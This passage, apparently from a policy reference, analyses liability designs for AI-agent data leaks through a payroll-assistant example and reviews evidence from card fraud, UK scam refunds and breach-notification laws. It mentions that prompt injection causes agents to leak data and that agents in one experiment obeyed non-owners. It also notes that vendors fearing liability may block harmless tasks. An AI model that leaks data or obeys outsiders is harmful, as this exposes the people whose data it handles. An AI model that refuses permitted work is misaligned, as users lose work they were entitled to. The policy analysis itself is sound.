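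The main objection to strict liability is that companies would withdraw useful features. The vendor earns $220,000 from the feature, but it may be worth more than that to others. If customers value it enough, the vendor can raise its prices by $30,000 in total and keep selling it. The feature disappears only if they won't pay the extra, which is a loss if many of the benefits go to people who aren't customers. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, gives the example of self-driving cars. Using them now may help make roads safer later, but today's buyers won't pay for that. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about general-purpose models. The objection is weaker for a payroll assistant, since most of its benefits go to the firm that pays for it.

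Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence can deal with the decision to offer a feature. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, however well it makes the drug. The Hand formula can produce the same result here, because withdrawing the feature is a precaution that would cost the vendor $70,000 in profit and prevent $100,000 of expected harm. If courts reasoned this way, negligence and strict liability would lead to the same choice. They mostly don't, and Shavell suggests this is because courts find it hard to work out the right level of an activity. The decision would be easier in the payroll example, where a judge would only have to consider whether the assistant should handle identity numbers while it can send data anywhere.

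American courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability for AI agents on their own initiative. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts would impose it on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as using explosives, and office software with a built-in agent is becoming common. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon. Even if they did, a plaintiff would still have to persuade a judge that office software with an agent, such as a payroll program, meets the danger requirement.

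### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) developed this into a legal test in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*. Instead of judging for itself whether a precaution was worth its cost, the court would decide which party was better placed to make that judgment and act on it, and would leave the loss with that party.

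For AI agents, Herbosch thinks this is usually the developer, which controls the training, design and safeguards and can spread the cost through its prices. He also thinks users' responsibility should grow with their ability to make an informed choice, so a doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool while knowing its error rate should share the blame. On that basis, the payroll firm would bear little of the loss unless it knew about the weakness or ignored a clear warning. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from Dean Ball's newsletter, also questions whether small businesses with little technical expertise should pay when a prompt injection they could not have foreseen harms a third party.

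Shavell points out that Calabresi's search for a single least-cost avoider depends on the assumption that one party can prevent the accident alone. That assumption is often wrong for AI agents. For example, a vendor can limit where an assistant sends data, while a payroll firm using the assistant can limit which records it opens.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how much the choices of both model suppliers and deployers matter. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had their own email accounts and could run commands on a computer. The agents disclosed sensitive information and obeyed people who were not their owners. The suppliers had trained the models, but the deployers, here the people running the experiment, had chosen to give the agents unrestricted command access. A rule that made only the suppliers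 pay would have given these deployers no reason to restrict that access.

### Splitting the loss between vendor and deployer

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will invest too little in preventing it. Shared liability is a response to this problem. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that leading AI companies are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share.

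However, dividing the loss in a way that seems fair can leave the flaw in place, even if every leak leads to a successful claim. If the vendor in the example pays half of every loss under strict liability, the defence saves it $150,000 a year, which is exactly what the defence costs. With any smaller share, the vendor would leave the defence out.

Negligence largely avoids this, as Shavell shows, because a careless vendor faces the whole loss if the deployer was careful. Another solution is to make each company fully liable to the affected people and let the companies divide the bill by fault afterwards, as Article 82 of the GDPR does. The payroll firm's contract could still defeat that arrangement. If the employees collect $20 million from the firm and the contract caps the vendor's contribution at $600,000, the defence would reduce the vendor's expected payments by at most $12,000 a year.

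Lawmakers could also divide only the harm that remains after everyone has been careful, an approach Guerra examines in *Sharing Residual Liability*. In the example, a careful vendor could pay up to 70 per cent of the remaining $100,000 and still have a reason to keep the feature, provided a careless vendor paid for everything. That would give the affected people more than negligence does without driving the feature off the market. But a court would have to judge the vendor's care as well as divide the loss, so this rule would lose much of strict liability's simplicity.

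### When most leaks lead to no liability

The discussion so far assumes that the vendor pays for every leak it is legally liable for. In practice, victims may not know about a leak, may be unable to trace their loss to it, or may have lost too little to sue. Shavell gives an example in which a victim loses $100 but would have to spend $200 on a lawsuit. The accident is certain unless the injurer spends $1 on a precaution that cuts the chance of an accident to 1 per cent. The threat of a suit would be well worth having because it would lead the injurer to take the precaution, but no victim has a financial reason to sue.

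Suppose that only one leak in five leads to liability. The expected bill for a vendor without the defence then falls from $400,000 to $80,000. That is less than the $150,000 the defence costs, so the vendor leaves it out under either rule. The vendor also keeps the feature under strict liability and earns $140,000 a year from it. Weak enforcement removes both of strict liability's advantages over having no rule.

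Courts could compensate by ordering the vendor to pay a multiple $m$ of the harm when they do find it liable. Under negligence, a vendor with the defence pays nothing, so it adds the defence if

$$0.2 \times m \times \$400{,}000 > \$150{,}000, \quad \text{that is, if } m > 1.875$$

Under strict liability, the vendor still pays for some leaks after adding the defence, so the defence saves it less:

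$$0.2 \times m \times (\$400{,}000 - \$100{,}000) > \$150{,}000, \quad \text{that is, if } m > 2.5$$

If the multiplier is between 2.5 and 3.5, a strictly liable vendor adds the defence and keeps the feature. Above 3.5, it withdraws the feature. Shavell's general formula sets the multiplier at one divided by the chance of liability, which gives a multiplier of five here. Expected payments then equal the harm, so the vendor makes the same choice as under full enforcement. A lower multiplier is enough to get this flaw fixed only because the defence is fairly cheap.

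Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that deterrence ordinarily justifies such extra damages only if the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Their argument would support extra damages for a silent leak from an inbox, but not for a leak that the vendor detected and announced the same day. American courts mostly base punitive damages on how badly the defendant behaved, so a vendor that ignored a report might have to pay them even if its leak was impossible to miss.

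Courts also limit punitive damages. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), a case about an oil spill, the US Supreme Court held that punitive damages in maritime cases should not exceed the ordinary damages. *Punitive Damages by Numbers* criticises the Court for basing this limit on the median ratio of punitive to ordinary damages in past verdicts, and finds no sound scientific basis for doing so. If courts applied the limit to data leaks, a vendor would pay at most twice the harm. In the example, that would be barely enough to get the flaw fixed under negligence, and not enough under strict liability.

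The alternative is to make liability more likely. With ordinary damages, the vendor adds the defence when more than 37.5 per cent of leaks lead to liability under negligence, or more than 50 per cent under strict liability.

### Fixed damages per person

A fixed payment for each affected person, such as California's, could increase both the damages and the number of claims. The payment will be too high for some people and too low for others, but Shavell notes that injurers often cannot tell in advance how badly a particular victim will suffer, so damages based on averages give them much the same incentive at lower legal cost. This reasoning does not hold when a precaution affects how serious the harm is. For example, a flat sum would give a vendor no more reason to keep an agent away from identity numbers than from email addresses. Legislators could address this by setting different sums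 for different kinds of data. Even a flat sum gives a vendor a reason to limit how many records an agent can open, because the vendor owes less when a leak affects fewer people.

In the example, the feature without the defence exposes an average of 1,000 people a year (2 per cent of 50,000). If $s$ is the fixed sum and $q$ is the share of leaks that lead to liability, a vendor that would owe nothing with the defence adds it if

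$$1{,}000 \times s \times q > \$150{,}000, \quad \text{that is, if } s > \frac{\$150}{q}$$

To change the vendor's choice, the award must exceed $150 if every leak leads to liability, or $750 if only one in five does. California's awards range from $107 to $799, so the minimum would be too low even if every leak led to liability, and only an award near the maximum would be enough if one in five did. California's law would also have to cover vendors clearly, which it does not do now.

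### Small vendors and compulsory insurance

A vendor can't pay more than it has. If its assets are $5 million, a $20 million leak costs it the same as a $5 million one. With full enforcement, the vendor in the example has a reason to add the defence only if its assets exceed $7.5 million under negligence, or $10 million under strict liability. The threshold is lower under negligence because a vendor that takes care isn't liable at all. Ramakrishnan uses this effect to argue against strict liability for AI disasters, which could bankrupt even the largest developers.

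In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance for training and deploying advanced AI systems, and supports strict liability and wider use of punitive damages. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care if the harm gets bigger. That concern is about catastrophes, but a single leak could also bankrupt a start-up selling a payroll assistant.

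Insurance improves security only if the insurer can see which precautions the vendor takes. If it can, a strictly liable vendor in the example would pay a premium of about $400,000 without the defence and $100,000 with it, and would add the defence to save the difference. Shavell warns that if the insurer charges everyone the same, compulsory cover can make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for their leaks. An insurer could check a list of approved destinations fairly easily, but judging how well a model resists injection would be harder.

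Compulsory insurance doesn't solve weak enforcement either. If one leak in five leads to liability, the premiums fall to $80,000 without the defence and $20,000 with it, so the $150,000 defence would save a vendor only $60,000. Weil and Arnold (2025), in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue more generally that insurance will probably not work without liability behind it.

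Premiums would weigh more heavily on small vendors, which have fewer customers to share the cost. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) responds to Kevin Frazier's argument that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. A uniform federal rule would remove the patchwork. The cost to small companies is harder to avoid, because a vendor that cannot afford to insure its product leaves the risk with the people whose data it handles. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by requiring insurance only for agents that read sensitive records and can send data out.

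Another option is to hold a larger company liable for a small vendor's breaches. Shavell describes how this works for contractors and their subcontractors, and for lenders that can refuse to finance a risky project. A large software platform that sells small vendors' agents through its store could refuse to list any that send data to unapproved addresses. But the platform might also protect itself by excluding all small vendors, which would reduce competition.

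### Open-source developers

A volunteer who publishes a free agent earns nothing from it, so almost any strict liability would be a reason to stop. The volunteer also cannot see who installs the agent or what data they give it. The Biden administration's March 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed shifting liability to software makers, but not to the open-source developer of a component that another company builds into a commercial product. The EU's Product Liability Directive has a similar exemption.

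This puts the responsibility on the company that turns the free software into a product. If a business builds a payroll assistant on an open model, it decides what the assistant can read and where it can send data, so it can add the defence without the model developer's help. Axios describes a harder case, in which a business runs such an agent on a cloud company's servers and the agent harms another company. The cloud company should probably pay only if it controlled the agent's tools or knew about the flaw.

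An exemption for everyone who publishes open software would be too broad, because large companies also release open models for commercial reasons. Ramakrishnan also points out that a developer that wants to avoid liability may prefer to release a model for anyone to download, because victims can trace harm more easily to a model that runs on its developer's servers, which can keep logs. Unlike strict liability, negligence partly corrects this incentive, because a court can treat choosing the riskier release without good reason as careless.

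### Safe harbours

The same 2023 strategy called for a safe harbour to protect companies that develop and maintain their software securely, which would give vendors some certainty about their liability. Shavell shows that when courts can misjudge how careful a company was, companies may spend too much on precautions to avoid liability. For AI vendors, this could mean blocking harmless tasks or showing users too many confirmation prompts.

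Whether the vendor addresses an out-of-scope flaw depends on what the standard requires. If the standard requires a list of approved destinations, and courts would otherwise hold the vendor liable for every leak, the vendor adds the list. If the standard requires only policies and training that cost $40,000 a year, the vendor pays for those to protect itself from liability and does not address the flaw. The affected people are then worse off than under ordinary negligence, because they have also lost their claim.

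A good standard would not be enough if enforcement is weak, because a vendor that faces an expected bill of only $80,000 will not spend $150,000 to avoid it. Legislators would therefore need to strengthen liability before offering protection from it. They could also make the protection lapse if the vendor receives a working demonstration of a leak and does not address it, since a certificate issued before the report is weak evidence about the reported flaw.

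### A duty to answer reports

Before any leak occurs, regulators will be able to enforce the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to handle vulnerabilities, and the researcher who reported the vulnerability can complain if nobody deals with it. If one leak in five leads to liability, the vendor in the example gains $70,000 a year by leaving out the defence under negligence, and $90,000 under strict liability. An expected fine larger than that gain would change its decision.

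A duty only to reply would achieve much less, because the vendor could meet it with a polite refusal. Ramakrishnan goes further, proposing that an AI developer whose fault harmed someone pay extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the incident or taken reasonable steps to do so. The developer could also pay more for failing to hire independent investigators. These proposals mainly concern the most advanced models, but they would also be appropriate for a vendor that closes reports without testing them.

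### A presumption of fault after a refused report

Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. If an AI system plainly malfunctions, for example by doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, a jury could infer without further evidence that the developer was careless. A stronger version of this rule would require the developer to prove that it was careful.

A narrower rule, which is this reference's own adaptation, would reverse the burden of proof only if a researcher had sent the vendor a working demonstration of a leak, the vendor had declined to fix it, and the same weakness later exposed someone's data. The vendor would then have to prove that it had taken reasonable care, and saying that the report was out of scope would not be enough. It could meet the burden by showing that it had limited where the agent could send data, or that every workable defence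 would have cost more than the harm it prevented.

The presumption's effect depends on why so few leaks lead to liability. Suppose victims can trace half of all leaks to the vendor and win 40 per cent of those cases, which gives the one-in-five rate. If the presumption raised their success rate to 80 per cent, 40 per cent of leaks would lead to liability. That is just above the 37.5 per cent at which the vendor adds the defence under negligence. The presumption would not increase liability for leaks that nobody discovers.

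The most serious objection is that vendors would stop accepting reports. Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages AI companies from investigating and disclosing risks, because the evidence they gather can be used against them. A vendor might close its reporting address so that it never has to refuse a report. More than a third of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied already had no such address. The presumption would therefore have to cover vendors that give researchers no reasonable way to report a flaw. It should also cover reports that a vendor accepts and then ignores for a set period, perhaps 90 days, which is a common deadline among security researchers.

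Vendors could fairly complain if thousands of automated reports exposed them to the presumption. Requiring each report to include a working demonstration that private data left the system would exclude most of them. A small vendor might still need more time, and one that reduced the danger while working on a full repair should be able to cite that in its defense.

Strict liability weakens a vendor's incentive to avoid reports of flaws, because the vendor pays whether or not it knew about the flaw. But Ramakrishnan notes that knowledge can still lead to punitive damages, so some of the incentive remains. Strict liability also gives victims' lawyers less reason to investigate how a company made its decisions. A negligence case over the payroll leak would therefore be more likely to make the closed report public, and the bad publicity might worry the vendor more than the damages.

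### The designs applied to the flaw in the example

The table assumes that one leak in five leads to liability unless the design itself changes that rate.

| Design | Proposed or adopted by | What happens to the out-of-scope flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Ramakrishnan, with changes | Vendor leaves it, unless damages exceed 1.875 times the harm |
| Strict liability | Vladeck, Morgan and Weil | Vendor leaves it, unless damages exceed 2.5 times the harm |
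| Fixed damages per person | California | Vendor fixes it if the sum exceeds $750 |
| Shared liability | Lior and Herbosch | Vendor leaves it, and a smaller share makes a fix less likely |
| Safe harbour | Biden administration | Vendor leaves it, because protection is worth only $80,000 |
| Duty to handle reports | European Union | Vendor fixes it if expected fines exceed $70,000 a year (negligence) or $90,000 (strict liability) |
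| Presumption after a refused report | This reference, adapting Ramakrishnan | Vendor fixes it if more than 37.5 per cent of leaks then lead to liability |
| Compulsory insurance | Weil | Vendor leaves it, unless insurers insist on the defence |

Some of these designs work better together. If the presumption raised the share of leaks that lead to liability to 40 per cent, the fixed sum needed to get the vendor to fix the flaw would fall from $750 to $375 per person, near the middle of California's current range. A vendor that had added the defence could still rebut the presumption and owe nothing.

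## What earlier changes in liability did to security

The economic case for liability depends on companies improving their security once they have to pay for its failures. Payment fraud is the best test of this, because governments and card companies have changed who pays for it several times and banks record the losses. The evidence on data breaches is weaker, and nobody has yet measured how liability rules affect leaks from AI agents.

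### Cash machines and the burden of proof

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson used a survey of cash machine fraud to compare how countries decided who bore the loss when a customer denied making a withdrawal. An American bank had to refund the customer unless it could prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

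This comparison covers only a few countries, which also differed in other ways, such as their banking systems and their criminals, so it cannot show how much of the gap was due to the burden of proof. It is still surprising that the banks with more liability did not spend more. Anderson suggests in *Liability and Computer Security* that this is because many security systems are at least as much about "shedding liability" as about reducing risk. AI vendors could also be tempted to use security features to shed liability. A confirmation prompt that hides where the data is going, like the one in Google's Antigravity, may help a vendor blame the user but does little to protect the data.

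Anderson's comparison comes closest to being evidence for a presumption of fault after a refused report, since it also concerns the burden of proof. But a bank customer can see a missing $200 on a statement, whereas the payroll employees would receive no statement showing that their identity numbers had gone to a stranger.

### The American chip-card deadline

American card networks moved some of the cost of fraud from banks to shops by changing their own rules. A chip card is very hard to copy because it generates a new code for each purchase, but the chip works only if the shop has a terminal that reads it. Before October 2015, the bank that issued a card generally paid for fraud in shops. After the change, the shop paid if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop had no chip terminal. The bank still paid if both had adopted chip technology or neither had. The new rule applied to petrol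 stations from October 2020.

The share of in-person credit and ordinary debit card payments made with chips rose from less than 5 per cent in 2015 to nearly 90 per cent in 2022, according to Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed. The change in liability was very probably the main cause, because the networks had announced it in 2011 and 2012 and hardly anyone was using chips when it took effect. However, it applied almost everywhere at once, so there is no group of unaffected shops for comparison.

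Fraud fell far less consistently. Hayashi calculated fraud rates for debit cards and found that they varied with the network that processed the payment. Some networks began as cash machine networks and usually require a PIN. Visa, Mastercard and Discover traditionally relied on a signature, which they stopped requiring in 2018.

| Fraud per $100 of in-person debit card spending | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
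| Counterfeit cards, PIN networks | 3.2 cents | 1.7 cents |
| Counterfeit cards, signature networks | 9.0 cents | 9.1 cents |
| Lost or stolen cards, PIN networks | 1.1 cents | 1.6 cents |
| Lost or stolen cards, signature networks | 1.6 cents | 4.5 cents |

On the signature networks, counterfeit fraud fell to 6.6 cents in 2017 and rose again afterward. Hayashi thinks this may be partly because criminals copied card data with hidden readers and made cards with deliberately damaged chips, which led terminals to fall back on the magnetic stripe. Both kinds of network had much the same liability rule, so the rule cannot explain the difference between them. In Australia and France, the counterfeit fraud rate in 2021 was about 0.1 cents.

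The rule did change who lost money. By 2021, shops were losing 7.9 cents per $100 on the signature networks and banks were losing 4.3 cents. No rule about cardholders' liability had changed, but their losses also rose, to 2.5 cents, and Hayashi could not establish why.

Criminals can also respond to a new safeguard by changing their methods. Anderson wrote that when Europe adopted chip cards, some types of fraud fell while "others have grown rapidly". Fraud losses on British cards were £594.9 million in 2025, and £423.5 million of that involved purchases made without presenting the card, such as online purchases (Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026)). But in the United States, the Kansas City Fed found no significant rise in such fraud on debit cards just after 2015. One possible reason is that criminals could still use counterfeit cards in shops and had less need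 to switch.

This rule offers a useful model for AI agents because it names a precaution and makes whoever left it out pay. A similar rule could make the vendor pay for a leak if its assistant had no list of approved destinations, and make the payroll firm pay if it had switched off a list the vendor supplied. Nobody would have to estimate the chance of a leak, and an inspector could check for the list before one happened. The American experience suggests that companies would install what the rule named and perhaps little else, so choosing the wrong precaution would be a serious mistake. Attackers would also look for ways to get past the list, as researchers did when they registered the expired domain on Salesforce's list.

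Card networks could impose their rule because they have agreements covering both banks and shops, and they process every payment. No company has quite that position between an AI vendor and a payroll firm. A platform that sells agents through its own store comes closest.

### Britain's compulsory refunds

Since October 2024, British banks and payment companies have had to refund most customers who are tricked into sending money to criminals. Many victims had previously received nothing, because they had authorised the payment themselves. The sending bank normally has to refund up to £85,000 per claim within five business days, and the receiving bank pays half. Many large banks had already been giving refunds under a voluntary code, so the rules made a bigger difference to receiving banks, which hold the criminals' accounts but had generally paid nothing.

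Over the first 18 months, banks refunded 88 per cent of the losses that the rule covers, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026). They rejected 3 per cent of claims because the customer had not taken enough care.

The PSR also commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which is unusually good evidence on a liability rule. The consultancy collected data from 23 payment firms and compared April to December 2023 with the rule's first year. It sorted scams by the date they happened and counted only those that victims reported within six months, because recent scams would otherwise look rarer than they were. Monthly losses were 21 per cent lower after the change, or £73 million a year. Losses per million pounds sent fell from £181 to £116.

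Because the rule covered every firm at once, Frontier had no control group and did not credit the rule with the whole fall. The PSR was less careful, announcing that losses had fallen by £73 million "due to the policy". Frontier's best evidence for the rule is the pattern across firms. The rate fell by 52 to 94 per cent at the five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size, but by at most 23 per cent at the five that had received the least, and at some of those it did not fall at all. Firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, partly by chance and partly because they have more to fix, but that is probably not enough to explain falls this large. One firm that had not followed the voluntary code told Frontier that its chief executive had ordered a review of its fraud controls, and called the new rule "the main driver behind the investment".

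British regulators had tried publicity first. From October 2023, the PSR published figures on how the 14 largest banking groups handled these scams. Banks used the figures to compare themselves with one another, but Frontier found little evidence that publication changed their fraud controls or led customers to switch banks. This suggests that naming careless AI vendors may not be enough to improve their security.

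Frontier's estimate of whether the rule was worth its cost depends heavily on what criminals turned to next. Victims lost £39 million more in 2025 than in 2023 to scams that sent money abroad, which the rule does not cover.

| Annual effect | £ million |
|---|---|
| Fall in domestic scam losses | +73 |
| Firms' extra spending on prevention and administration | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **+17 to +29** |
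| Estimated fall in scams that victims had not yet reported | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit with both adjustments** | **−4 to +8** |

Frontier still thinks the rule was probably worthwhile, because scams might have increased without it. It also found no sign that customers became less careful once they could expect a refund. But only 24 per cent of customers had heard of the rule, so this is weak evidence of how they would behave if they all knew about it.

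More recent figures suggest that the early fall may not have lasted. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, recorded £257.5 million of losses to these scams in the first half of 2025. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports £316 million for the first half of 2026. UK Finance counts more kinds of payment than the rule covers, and it counts a scam when the bank closes the case, so its figures may include scams that predate the rule. Frontier attributed the 2025 increase to late reporting, since victims of investment scams may take 18 months to report them. That explanation is weaker for 2026, when the rule had been in force for more than a year.

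UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) argues that refunds help victims but are not stopping the fraud. This view is unsurprising, since UK Finance represents the companies that pay the refunds. But it has a point that the rule leaves out online platforms, which pay none of the refunds even though 58 per cent of cases started there in the first half of 2026.

Like a receiving bank before 2024, an AI vendor controls part of the system but usually pays for little of the harm. The large falls at the worst receiving firms suggest that even a half share can matter to a company that used to pay nothing. But sending banks that already refunded their customers paid less on each refund once the bill was split. Legislators who copied the split for agents would need to make sure it did not reduce the vendor's share where the vendor would otherwise have paid in full.

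Data breaches mostly lack the other conditions that helped the British rule. Every payment has an amount, a date and two identifiable banks, so working out who owes what is fairly simple. A stolen identity number has no agreed value and carries no record of where the thief got it. A fixed sum per person would remove the need to value the number, but not the need to trace its source.

Firms can also learn more from frequent losses than from rare ones. British victims made about 35,000 scam payments a month after the rule took effect, so a bank could change its controls and soon see whether its losses fell. A vendor whose assistant has a 2 per cent chance of leaking each year would wait 50 years, on average, for one leak, and would learn almost nothing about its defences from its own losses.

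Regulators would have the same difficulty. If 1,000 vendors each faced that 2 per cent chance, they would have about 20 leaks a year between them, and a 21 per cent improvement would reduce this to about 16. The total could easily vary that much by chance, so it might take many years to find out whether a liability rule had worked.

### Breach notification laws

Notification laws require a company to tell people when it has lost their data. They don't make the company compensate anyone, but they make a breach more expensive through the cost of notifying people and the damage to the company's reputation. California's law was the first, and 45 states had one by the end of 2009.

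Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that these laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent. They used complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted their laws at different times, they could compare changes in states that had just passed a law with changes elsewhere, while allowing for differences in income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. They attributed up to 35 per cent of known identity thefts to company breaches, so their estimate, taken at face value, implies a fall of at most about 2 per cent in all known identity theft.

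The result is also rather uncertain. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that a 2008 version, with data up to 2007, found a fall of only 2 per cent, and iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* quotes its conclusion that the effect was not statistically significant. A later draft by Romanosky and colleagues, covering the full period, put the fall at 5.7 per cent. The complaints are also a weak measure, because many victims never complain and most do not know how the thief got their details.

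Even if the laws reduced identity theft, companies may not have improved their security. Romanosky and colleagues describe two ways the laws could work. Companies might protect data better to avoid having to announce a breach, or people notified of a breach might freeze their credit before a thief can use it. Only better protection would reduce the number of breaches, but the study measures the combined effect of both.

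*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* examines the laws that states passed from 2003 to 2018 and finds no decrease in the number or size of breaches. But Romanosky and colleagues had deliberately avoided counting breaches, because notification laws force companies to report incidents they would once have kept quiet, and the extra reports could hide a real improvement. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question "far from settled", which seems right.

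The details of a breach notification law may matter more than whether a state has one. Kesari (2024) compared each state that changed its law with a weighted mix of similar states that had not. A basic duty to notify and a right for individuals to sue each had only a small effect on identity theft reports. Requiring companies to notify state regulators as well reduced reports by about 10 per cent, according to the abstract that Public Citizen reproduces. Laws that made companies announce even low-risk breaches increased reports by 4 per cent. Perhaps people who receive too many letters stop reading them, though nobody has shown this.

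Kesari's result on regulators would be the most useful for AI agents, if it holds up. An employee who gets a breach letter from an employer may never learn which AI assistant leaked the data, but a regulator that received reports from 30 payroll firms could notice that they all used the same one. The small effect of private lawsuits is less relevant, because the right to sue mostly covers missing or late notices, not the poor security that led to the breach.

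Notification also tends to embarrass the wrong company. In the payroll example, the employers would send the letters, which might not name the vendor, and would probably take most of the blame. A company can also give notice only of a leak it has found, which seriously limits notification when the data leaves from the vendor's servers.

### Share prices, fines and security spending

Acquisti and other researchers found in 2006 that a company's share price fell by 0.6 per cent on the day it disclosed a privacy breach, but that the effect was short-lived, according to a review by Romanosky and colleagues. For a company worth $10 billion, that fall is $60 million, more than most fines and settlements in data breach cases. But a company that expects its shares to recover has less reason to change its products. Telang and Wattal found in 2007, according to the same review, that software vendors'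 shares also fell when someone announced a vulnerability in their products. This gives vendors a reason to write safer software, but also to keep quiet about reported flaws.

The clearest figure for how liability affects security spending is Frontier Economics' estimate that payment firms spent £31 million to £41 million a year on preventing scams because of the British refund rule. The estimate relies partly on what the firms said about their motives, and some had planned to spend more anyway.

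No comparable study appears to have measured how much companies spend on security because of data protection fines. This would be hard to measure because large fines are rare and a company may increase its spending because of the breach itself. Fines also give companies much weaker feedback than refunds do. A British bank pays for scams every week and can see which controls save it money, whereas Meta was fined over its "View As" design more than six years after the breach. Even if fines did increase spending, that would not show that security had improved, as Anderson's example of American banks shows.

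### Safe harbour laws

Several states have tried to encourage good security by offering protection from lawsuits. Ohio's 2018 law gives a company a defence to some data breach claims if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework. Utah passed a similar law in 2021. Connecticut's law, passed the same year, protects such companies only from punitive damages.

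Nobody appears to have measured whether these laws reduced breaches. The effect would be hard to measure, because a company that operates nationally still faces claims in states that offer no protection, and companies that already met the standard gain the defence without changing anything.

There is better evidence on a narrower protection. Many notification laws don't require a company to report lost data if the data was encrypted. Miller and Tucker (2011) studied American hospitals and found that this exemption encouraged them to encrypt patients' records. They found no matching fall in publicised data losses, and losses from insider fraud and missing equipment rose. Like the chip-card deadline, the exemption succeeded only in getting organisations to adopt the precaution it rewarded.

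Encryption gives little protection against insiders or AI agents that are allowed to open the records, so a safe harbour based on encryption would not prevent the payroll leak.
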